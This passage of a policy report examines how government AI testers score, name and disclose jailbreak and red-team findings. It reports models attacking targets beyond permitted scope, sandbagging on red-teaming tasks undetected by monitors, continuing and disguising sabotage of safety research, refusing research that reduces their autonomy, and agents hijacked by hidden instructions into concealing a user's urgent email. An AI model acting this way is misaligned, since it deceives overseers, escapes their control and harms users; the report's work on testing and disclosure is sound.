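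Time to jailbreak also measures only how long it takes to find the attack. A universal jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to develop may take the next person a few seconds to paste, so the measure is most useful while the jailbreak remains secret.

### When the model's behaviour distorts the result

A model can get a good score by cheating, and testers who check only whether it produced the answer could mistake this for skill at the assigned problem. OpenAI tested for such cheating on the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic collection of hacking tasks, by planting a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem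 legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

OpenAI's test also ranks the two models in the opposite order to AISI's. Astra respected the boundary better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test, where the temptation was a planted shortcut, but worse in AISI's, where it was somebody else's software project. OpenAI acknowledges that its test covered only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. AISI warns that it tested a limited range of scenarios. A testing body can fairly report that a named model overstepped in a particular kind of situation, but it would need several different tests before calling one model generally less obedient than another.

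The wording of a question can also decide which models look bad. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it would say, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch in five of the six other models they compared. When they asked only whether the software maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Models may also suspect that they are in a test, which can push a result in either direction. Astra sometimes cited its artificial surroundings as a reason for attacking, so its attack rate in real use might be lower. AISI also found that Astra voiced such suspicions more often than the two older models, which may explain part of the increase from 6% to 29%. But the suspicions weren't always sound. Astra once concluded that a file's digital fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had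 64. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes have given an excuse rather than its real reason.

The result for Claude Opus 5.5 may instead err in its developer's favour. The model didn't attack in the experiments that re-created AISI's July incident, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that also tested Astra before release, similarly said that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting.

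AISI has dealt with the problem in two ways. In September it published Astra's attack rate with a discussion of simulation awareness, but in its investigation of Mythos 5 it left Astra out of one set of experiments because Astra's awareness was too high to support firm conclusions. The difference is defensible because an attack outside the permitted scope breaks the instructions whether or not the target is real, while those experiments tried to establish what the model believed about the target. AISI also advises counting bad behaviour as evidence even when a model suspects it is in a simulation, which makes practical sense because some models describe real use as a simulation.

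A model may also perform below its ability. In December 2025, UK AISI said it had not yet detected a model deliberately underperforming in its tests. Eleven months later, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. A low capability score is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than it was a year earlier. A testing body that uses a model to attack other models may also get less than the model's best work.

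Finally, the tested version may differ from the one on sale. Apollo had three days to test a version of Astra that OpenAI described as near-final and representative. AISI also tested Astra before its release and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so comparisons with those models may be unreliable too. A testing body can ask the developer for a version identifier and a written list of later changes. If the finding concerns public safeguards, the testing body can also repeat the attack through an ordinary account the day before publication.

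### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Even a well-documented jailbreak may be trivial or dangerous, and there was no agreed way to express the difference when the US government acted over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria, which the company was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
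- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

Anthropic described the proposal as a work in progress and said it expected to share more details. The June text explains what would make each score low or high, but gives no points or weights.

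Two hypothetical jailbreaks show why the weight given to each factor matters. The first is circulating on a public forum and works on the first try, but it only gets a model to explain flaws in one kind of outdated software, which weaker models will also explain. A specialist team found the second after weeks of work and has told nobody. It gets a model to help with nearly every kind of hacking task at a level useful to an expert, but only after skilled prompting and many retries.

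| Criterion | Forum jailbreak | Specialists' jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low | High |
| Breadth | Low | High |
| Ease of weaponization | High | Low |
| Discoverability | High | Low |

The two jailbreaks get the same score under equal weights, although the second is clearly more worrying. The forum jailbreak gives people nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, however many use it. A sensible scale would therefore cap the overall score when the capability gain is low.

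The scores can also change. If someone leaked the specialists' jailbreak, its discoverability would go from low to high within hours, and a careless government report could have the same effect. Capability gain tends to fall over time as weaker models catch up. Any published score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the testers used for comparison.

The criteria fit cyberattacks better than some other dangers. A jailbreak that worked for a single request about a biological weapon would score low on breadth but could still be extremely serious. The criteria also don't cover AISI's main finding about Astra, because nobody had jailbroken the model.

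One objection is that developers shouldn't write the scale by which governments and customers will judge them. Anthropic's proposal illustrates the conflict of interest. In the same post, the company classed the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. It also stressed that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in the case that led to the government's action, an argument that corresponds to its own first criterion, capability gain. A developer can also manipulate this criterion by choosing which models to compare with. And if one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, the scale will rate jailbreaks of other companies' models as less severe.

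The criterion is still reasonable, and an independent tester would probably include it. Developers also know things outsiders don't, such as which jailbreaks people are using and what their classifiers catch. A company that helped write a scale will find it harder to dismiss a high score later. If governments wrote a scale alone, they would need much of the same information from the companies, and under voluntary arrangements the companies could ignore the result.

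Who assigns the scores probably matters more than who drafted the criteria. A public body could use Anthropic's four criteria, add a fifth for the seriousness of the possible harm, choose its own comparison models, and publish its evidence for each score. A developer that disagreed would have to say which score was wrong and why, which is harder than calling a jailbreak "narrow".

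## Naming the developer, using a pseudonym, or not publishing

A testing body with a sound finding can publish it with the model's name, publish it with the name hidden, or keep it private. The British and American governments have done all of these since 2024, so we can compare what readers learned from each.

### What a name adds

If red-team findings name the models, someone choosing a chatbot for a hospital can compare products or ask the supplier what it has fixed. They can't do much with the news that some unnamed chatbots are easy to jailbreak. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, written for business readers, used AISI's first two named evaluations to report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research but had less robust guardrails, and that o1 had problems with reliability and tools. It also mentioned tests of 22 anonymised models,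 which had produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts, but it could tell buyers only that all 22 were vulnerable.

When a government names the developer in a published finding, legislators can ask the company to explain itself and can check the finding against the company's promises. Developers probably also fix a flaw sooner when customers know about it.

The main argument against naming the developer is that testers may lose their access. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal safety monitors. OpenAI kept working with AISI after the critical report on GPT-6 Astra, but a company that is smaller or more sensitive to criticism might not.

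Naming can also be unfair to the companies that share most with testers, because they are likely to be named most often, while a company that shares nothing has no bad results published. A testing body can reduce this unfairness by running the same test on other companies' models, as Järviniemi and colleagues did after Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test.

Naming a model may also help attackers, but how much depends on the attack. A list of the models that are easiest to jailbreak would save time for someone who wants help making a weapon, because they can choose among models. It would be less useful to someone who wants to hijack a particular company's AI agent, because they have to attack whichever model that company uses. Either attacker could also find the weak models by trying a known attack on each, so naming a model usually helps them much less than publishing the text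 of a working attack.

### The five colours

UK AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit in Seoul. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers five models from major developers, all already in public use, and calls them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute didn't explain why it used pseudonyms.

The researchers asked the models more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology, and most models answered about as well as experts with PhD-level training. The best models solved over half of 83 hacking puzzles written for high-school students but struggled with puzzles for university students. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and Green completed less than 10%. No model completed a task that would take an expert many hours.

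AISI reported jailbreak results for every model except Yellow. The researchers used a public set of harmful requests and a private set they had written themselves. They used a single basic attack on each model, either pasting the request into a fixed template or rewriting it in a few automated steps. Without any attack, most models rarely complied, though Green answered up to 28% of the private harmful requests. Under attack, each of these models complied with almost every request at least once in five tries. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported compliance rates of 90–100%.

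To find out whether jailbroken models still gave correct answers, the researchers asked harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the attack. Accuracy didn't fall substantially.

A legislator who wanted to know whether developers' safeguards worked had little need for the models' names, because the safeguards failed on all four. The names would have been more useful to a school choosing a chatbot, because the model called Green sometimes answered undisguised harmful requests and the school couldn't tell which product that was. Readers could follow each colour across tests, but they couldn't retest Green a few months later to see whether its developer had improved it. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, and told the public that its work offered no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

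Journalists named some developers, although AISI hadn't said whether it had tested their models. In the Scottish magazine *Holyrood*, Villegas's (2024) *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* set the results beside safety statements by OpenAI, Meta and Google. TechRadar's *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to* mentioned the same three companies. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* concluded that AI systems might not be as safe as their creators claim, which cast suspicion on every developer.

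TechRadar also wrote that five models were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks, when AISI had reported jailbreak results for only four. Yellow wasn't among the four, so its unnamed developer shared the blame for a test that didn't include its model. The developer could have corrected the mistake only by identifying Yellow as its own, which would also have revealed that its model gave more incomplete answers to the science questions than the others did.

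Pseudonyms may not hide the models' identities for long. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that people had already begun to guess them. The BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, doubted that AISI had tested GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. She was probably right about GPT-4o. OpenAI had launched it only a week earlier, and UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* says the tests took place in April on publicly available models.

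Many of the hacking puzzles and one set of harmful requests were public, so anyone with accounts at the main developers could have tried to identify the models by running the same tests and looking for matching scores. To prevent this, a testing body would need to use private questions or publish less precise results.

### Trends without names

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI combined results from more than 30 systems and did not label them by model or company. It gave its reason twice in similar words, saying that the report was meant to show broad trends and not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". That does not explain why AISI chose to leave comparisons out.

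AISI could have given a better reason for not naming the companies, which is that named scores might have misled buyers about the product on sale. It disclosed that it had tested some models before release or with safeguards different from the public version's. It could have avoided misleading buyers by stating the test conditions beside each name, as it later did for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also withheld details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse, but that aim justifies hiding methods, not company names.

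The report still compares developers to some extent. AISI attributed weak safeguards mostly to a lack of effort and to companies' choices about which systems to protect best. This is a serious criticism of some developers, but readers can't tell which ones.

AISI did name companies when it described progress, listing OpenAI's safety training technique and Anthropic's classifiers among the measures behind the improvement. The badly defended systems could still have come from these two companies, because companies don't use their best defences on every system.

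Aggregate results are most useful to legislators deciding whether the whole industry needs minimum standards, because that decision depends on how much protection varies and whether it is improving. Buyers learn to ask about safeguards, but not which developer to buy from.

### One competition, two accounts

In late 2025 the red-teaming company Gray Swan ran a public competition, supported by AISI, CAISI and several developers, in which participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in what the agents read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, an assistant was checking its user's inbox for urgent messages, and a successful attack made it mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

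*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names all 13 models tested. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Three members of CAISI's staff are among the co-authors. CAISI wrote in its post about the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that the models "differed sharply" and that such comparisons could help users judge the risks of models they might adopt. But the post did not rank the models, so readers had to go to the paper for that comparison. DeepSeek was the only developer whose weaknesses CAISI described by name, and those came from an earlier evaluation.

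Publishing names through a research partner lets a government body inform the public without putting a ranking on an official website. But a legislator or buyer who reads only the official post misses the most useful result. Naming only a Chinese company in that post also looks selective.

Google might reasonably have asked whether the ranking was fair, because Anthropic had proposed the competition and Anthropic's model did best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also have staff among the co-authors, but Google has none. The design partly addresses this concern. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't single out a company they disliked, and most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160).

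The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others. This probably didn't cause Gemini's poor result, because reasoning made the Chinese model Kimi K2 somewhat harder to hijack in a later test. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as a measure of security in real use. Attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked vendors to turn off additional filters.

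Results that name a developer also go out of date. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer who remembered only that Google had ranked last would have judged the newer model unfairly.

Repeating the test helps with this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. A company that expects another round in a few months has less reason to treat one bad ranking as an ambush, and it has a deadline for improving.

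Dziemian and colleagues named the models but withheld most of what attackers would need. They released the test environment, kept back most of the attack texts, and gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models. They also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after checking that none worked on any closed model in their tests. This protected customers of the closed models but left Qwen's users exposed. Because Qwen is open-weight, Alibaba can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

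### The exercise NIST never reported

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public red-teaming, as part of the ARIA programme for assessing AI's risks and impacts. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a 2025 *Wired* story, lists four targets: Meta's Llama model, Synthesia's avatar generator, the Anote modelling platform and a security system made by Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns.

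*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account. The owners of the systems had applied to take part. The organisers chose the attackers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. Two teams tried to make the systems misbehave in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's own framework for the risks of generative AI was a useful guide for red-teaming.

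The participants found 139 ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The participants also found some of the framework's categories too vague to use.

NIST never published the report. A participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, noting that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. The organisers' paper names none of the companies and attributes the exercise to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

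According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials had withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said it had already been "very difficult" to publish similar work under President Biden. One participant suspected opposition to research touching on diversity, and another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. The unnamed sources offer different explanations, so the political motive is plausible but unproven.

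The usual reasons for not publishing don't fit this case well. The models' owners had volunteered, so NIST didn't have to rely on reluctant companies for access, though the owners may not have agreed to publication. The risk of helping attackers could justify leaving out the prompts, but hardly withholding the whole report, which also assessed NIST's own framework.

Not publishing didn't keep the findings secret either, and it left NIST unable to explain them. When the story came out, the public learned that Llama had a weakness in four languages and that testers had found 139 ways past the safeguards. The coverage didn't include how many attempts the testers had needed or which version of Llama they had attacked. By then, anyone running Llama for Marathi speakers had gone about ten months without a public warning from the government that had sponsored the test.

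NIST eventually published results from the wider programme in November 2025. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. In one scenario, testers tried to get a chatbot to reveal television spoilers. NIST presented the pilot mainly as a demonstration of how to measure AI systems. The American government could evidently still publish red-teaming work under President Trump, at least when the work was about method.

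### Results that find nothing wrong

AISI has also named models when it found little to criticise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks such as helping to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. It could sabotage the research by deliberately doing it badly.

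The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some cases, but all those that people checked were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. UK AISI's blog post about the work, *Investigating models for misalignment*, mentioned only the three Anthropic models, so people who read only the post didn't learn that the researchers had found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5 either.

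A result like this can sound more reassuring than it is. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might commit sabotage only when confident it won't be caught. When asked, the models could also distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work. The researchers could read the Anthropic models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, so their evidence about GPT-5 was weaker.

Even without these problems, finding no cases doesn't mean the rate is zero. AISI's later version of the test has 297 scenarios. If a model went through each once without sabotage, and the runs were independent, its true rate could still be as high as about 1% (1 − 0.05^(1/297), the upper limit at 95% confidence). An AI company that gave such a model thousands of similar tasks could see dozens of cases of sabotage.

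UK AISI's later round, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), covers four newer Anthropic models. None sabotaged research unprompted, and the two newest, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help. Readers could recognise the drop in refusals as an improvement only because AISI had published the earlier round.

AISI had also added a harder test, in which the model took over a task after sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview presented its work as innocent 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI published these results in a collaboration with Anthropic, so a testing body can work closely with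 a developer and still publish unfavourable findings about its models.

If AISI had published only the bad results, readers would have learned that Mythos Preview continued and disguised sabotage, but not that it never started any or that Opus 4.7 did neither.

Publishing only failures can also make the company with the lower failure rate look worse. Suppose a testing body examines twelve models from one company, of which three fail, and two from another, both of which fail. Readers would see three failures for the first company and two for the second, although only a quarter of the first company's models failed and all of the second's did. The first company would also learn that sharing fewer models brings less bad publicity.

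Suppose instead that the body publishes only with the developer's consent, and companies consent only when the results are good. The public would then see nine passes from the first company and nothing from the second. Every published result would be true, but readers would think no model had failed. A suspicious reader might take the second company's absence as a bad sign, but only if the body had disclosed that it tested that company's models.

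Companies could also influence the record before any test begins by agreeing only to tests they expect to pass. They would then have little need to veto results. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that people can game evaluations by choosing strategically which ones to use.

For products already in public use, naming is the better default, provided the testing body also names the models that do well. Pseudonyms are easier to defend when the researchers are mainly trying out a new method, or when all the models fail in much the same way. If publication would endanger people, the body can usually delay it or leave out the method. The options affect the people concerned in different ways:

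| Option | Developer | User | Legislator | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named finding | Faces pressure to fix a flaw and may look worse than untested rivals; can cite a good result | Can compare products and ask about repairs | Can question the company and check its claims | Learns which model is weak, but still needs a working attack |
| Pseudonyms | Avoids direct blame but shares the suspicion; gets no public credit for a good result | Learns how common a weakness is, but not which product has it | Can argue for general rules, but can't hold one company to account | Has to work out which model is which or test them all |
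| Aggregate trends | Avoids blame for weak safeguards | Learns what to ask a supplier | Sees whether the industry is improving and how much companies differ | Learns which kinds of system tend to be weak |
| No publication | Avoids publicity unless the finding leaks | Gets no warning | Depends on private briefings and leaks | Gets no help from the government, but can keep using a flaw nobody has fixed |

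## Giving the developer notice and deciding how much method to reveal

A testing body that plans to name a model has to decide when to tell the developer and how much of the attack to describe publicly. Software security researchers faced both questions long before chatbots. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline.

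### How coordinated disclosure works in software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of an American software research institute, has passed reports of flaws from finders to software companies since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the work into six phases:

1. **Discovery.** Someone finds the flaw.
2. **Reporting.** The finder tells the company, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
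3. **Validation and prioritization.** The company checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. **Remediation.** The company develops and tests a fix.
5. **Public awareness.** The finder, the company or the coordinator publishes the flaw and the remedy.
6. **Deployment.** Users install the fix.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard. It tells the company its plans beforehand, but the company can't stop publication. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough enough deadline for a large organisation. It also says that people who find flaws often publish on their own to force a repair when they see no prospect of orderly publication.

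Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the technical details. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces the company, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because the technical details stay private until the deadline. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

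A government could do the same with a jailbreak, naming the model in the first week and keeping the method private. Attackers would learn little from the announcement, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But the public would have a company's name and no way to judge how serious the problem was, so naming the model early makes most sense when customers can act on the warning before the full report appears.

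### What carries over to jailbreaks

Some flaws in AI products fit the software procedure well. In 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The testers at first thought nobody could exploit them, but later built an attack that worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported the attack immediately and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

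A programmer can often find the faulty line of code behind a software bug, but a jailbreak is usually harder to trace because a model's behaviour comes from its training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in machine learning are often harder to identify precisely than other software flaws, though they can be easy to exploit.

In *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post of September 2025, the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered how far the software approach applies to AI. They welcomed programmes that invite outsiders to report jailbreaks, but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before opening a programme,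 and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They left open how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the two agencies also said that developers first need mature security and disclosure processes, or they might mishandle the reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

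A developer may not respond to a report sent to its safety address. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. A government would presumably get more attention, but it should still agree on a named contact with the developer before testing.

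**The developer may not be able to patch the model completely.** From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Towards the end, it was still possible to find a universal jailbreak, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. A testing body that waits for a complete fix may therefore never publish. It can instead wait until the original attack fails, then report how hard it was to find another.

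Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. Repairs that extensive could easily take longer than 45 days, and a testing body could reasonably allow more time for them, as CERT/CC does for difficult repairs.

**A fix can make a model refuse more harmless requests.** After the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that checks only whether the attack still works, so testers should also try a set of harmless requests before and after the fix.

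**One technique may affect several companies.** When many software products share a faulty component, CERT/CC coordinates with all the makers at once. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that universal jailbreaks need similar coordination. If a testing body tells only the company whose model it attacked, other companies' customers stay exposed. If it tells every company, a leak becomes more likely. It could first try the attack on other leading models, then notify all the affected companies on the same day and give each one only its own results.

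A confidentiality agreement with one company can prevent a researcher from warning another about the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, don't clearly allow such warnings. A government should therefore get written permission to warn other companies before it accepts access. Outsiders could report AI flaws through FLARE-AI, an open-source tool built by researchers from six American universities and released in July 2026, which sends the reports into CERT/CC's process.

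Released weights can't be recalled, so any attack text that a testing body publishes may keep working on copies people have already downloaded, as with the published attacks on Qwen. Notice is still useful if it also reaches the companies that run the model for customers, because they can add their own classifiers. Project Zero's early announcements serve a similar purpose, since a fix doesn't protect users until downstream companies have passed it on.

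### Advance sight, correction, reply and veto

Developers sometimes ask to be "consulted" before publication, which can mean any of four rights:

- **Advance sight** lets the developer read the finding before the public does. CERT/CC and Project Zero both tell the company about a flaw before they publish the details.
- **Correction of errors** lets it point out mistakes in time for the testers to fix them. CERT/CC asks companies whether a report describes a real vulnerability and, if they think it doesn't, why not.
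- **A published reply** lets readers see the developer's objections next to the finding. CERT/CC copies a company's statement word for word into its published note, even if the company sends it after publication.
- **A veto** lets the developer stop publication. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons forbids participants to disclose even resolved ones without its consent, and OpenAI's equivalent covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report.

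The bounty rules bind the outside researchers who sign them, not governments. Secrecy before a fix protects the public, but a rule that also covers resolved jailbreaks does more to protect the company's reputation than the public. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 gives the company less control. It requires no confidentiality agreement, lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company, and allows them to tell other affected developers. Without a deadline, however, the company could still block publication by never agreeing on a date.

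When Anthropic finds a flaw in another company's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity, after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out. It would therefore struggle to argue that a government should not be allowed to set a deadline for Anthropic's own models, although it could fairly say that jailbreaks take longer to repair.

The British government's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI leave these rights open. The AI Security Institute (AISI) still showed both companies the results in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* before publication, and they verified its claims about what was new. AISI withheld the attack text, the code and some other details.

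In September 2025 the companies had more control over what was disclosed. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* was a short post that referred readers to the companies' websites for details, and NIST did the same for CAISI's findings. The public even learned AISI's opinion of OpenAI's improved safeguards from OpenAI. The companies disclosed real weaknesses, but they chose which ones to describe and what context to add. For example, OpenAI fairly pointed out that the testers had tools and information that real attackers wouldn't have.

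A developer that sees a draft report in advance can publish its own version first or lobby ministers to change it. To limit this risk, the testing body can send the technical evidence early, so that the developer can start on a fix, but hold back the draft report until about two weeks before publication. The notice should also be in writing. In June 2026 Anthropic complained that the US government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak behind the action against Fable 5, which left the company to work out which report officials were relying on.

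### A law for officials who name manufacturers

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has had to balance warnings against fairness to companies for decades. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies when the commission wants to publish information that would let the public readily identify a product's manufacturer. According to CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), the commission must, where practicable, give the manufacturer notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the purposes of the Act. In 2008, Congress cut the waiting period between notice and publication from 30 days to 15.

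The commission publishes the manufacturer's comments with the disclosure, but the Code of Federal Regulations lets the manufacturer ask the commission to keep them private. If the commission rejects an objection about accuracy, the U.S. Code generally requires it to wait at least five more days before publishing, during which the manufacturer can go to court. The rules on notice don't apply to an imminent hazard, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

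If the commission finds that it has published something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product or company, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commission interpretation* requires it to take reasonable steps to retract it "in a manner equivalent to" the original disclosure. A footnote would therefore not be enough to correct an error announced at a press conference. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gave the commission 30 working days to act on a retraction request, with extensions for good cause. That would be slow for AI, because a developer may have launched another model by then.

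Critics say that section 6(b) delays warnings and that people die as a result. Consumer Reports (2023), a consumer organisation that wants Congress to repeal the section, gives the example of the Rock 'n Play, a baby sleeper. The commission knew of at least 14 deaths connected to it as early as 2017. Because of section 6(b), its May 2018 warning to parents mentioned only "infant inclined sleep products". The public learned of the danger from this product in April 2019, after the commission accidentally released protected information to Consumer Reports. The manufacturer then recalled 4.7 million sleepers, and the recall notice cited over 30 infant deaths. By contrast, the American car safety agency can warn drivers about a model without waiting for its maker to comment.

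The commission replied in August 2025 that it did not think section 6(b) prevented it from publishing information about specific products. It said it had developed other tools for warning the public but did not say what they were. It also withdrew a proposed reform of its rules. Trade associations had objected to an earlier version because they thought it would lead to misleading disclosures and discourage companies from cooperating.

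The Rock 'n Play case is strong evidence against the commission's reply. But the statute's waiting periods add up to about three weeks, so they alone can't explain a delay of nearly a year. Consumer Reports blames the threat of lawsuits, which draws the commission into long negotiations. A testing body could therefore adopt the short comment period, the published reply and the duty to retract without much of the delay, provided it alone decides when the discussion ends. The trade associations' worry about cooperation matters more for AISI, which relies on voluntary access, than for a regulator with legal powers. AISI therefore has a reason to give companies a fair hearing, but not a veto over publication.

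Legal scholars have studied the same problem across the American government. Ernest Gellhorn's *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973) argued that an official announcement can punish a company before any hearing, and that courts offer little remedy afterwards. In 1959, for example, the health secretary warned shortly before Thanksgiving that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Sales collapsed, even for uncontaminated berries. Gellhorn wanted agencies to adopt written standards for such announcements. Nathan Cortez's *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (2011) found that few had done so, although they could now spread an accusation much faster.

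AISI's findings can have a similar effect. The institute can't fine a developer, but a hospital that reads an unfavourable report may cancel its contract the same day, and a later correction may not restore the contract. A written standard would also help the institute, because a developer that has had its week to comment can't easily claim it had no warning.

### How much of the method to print

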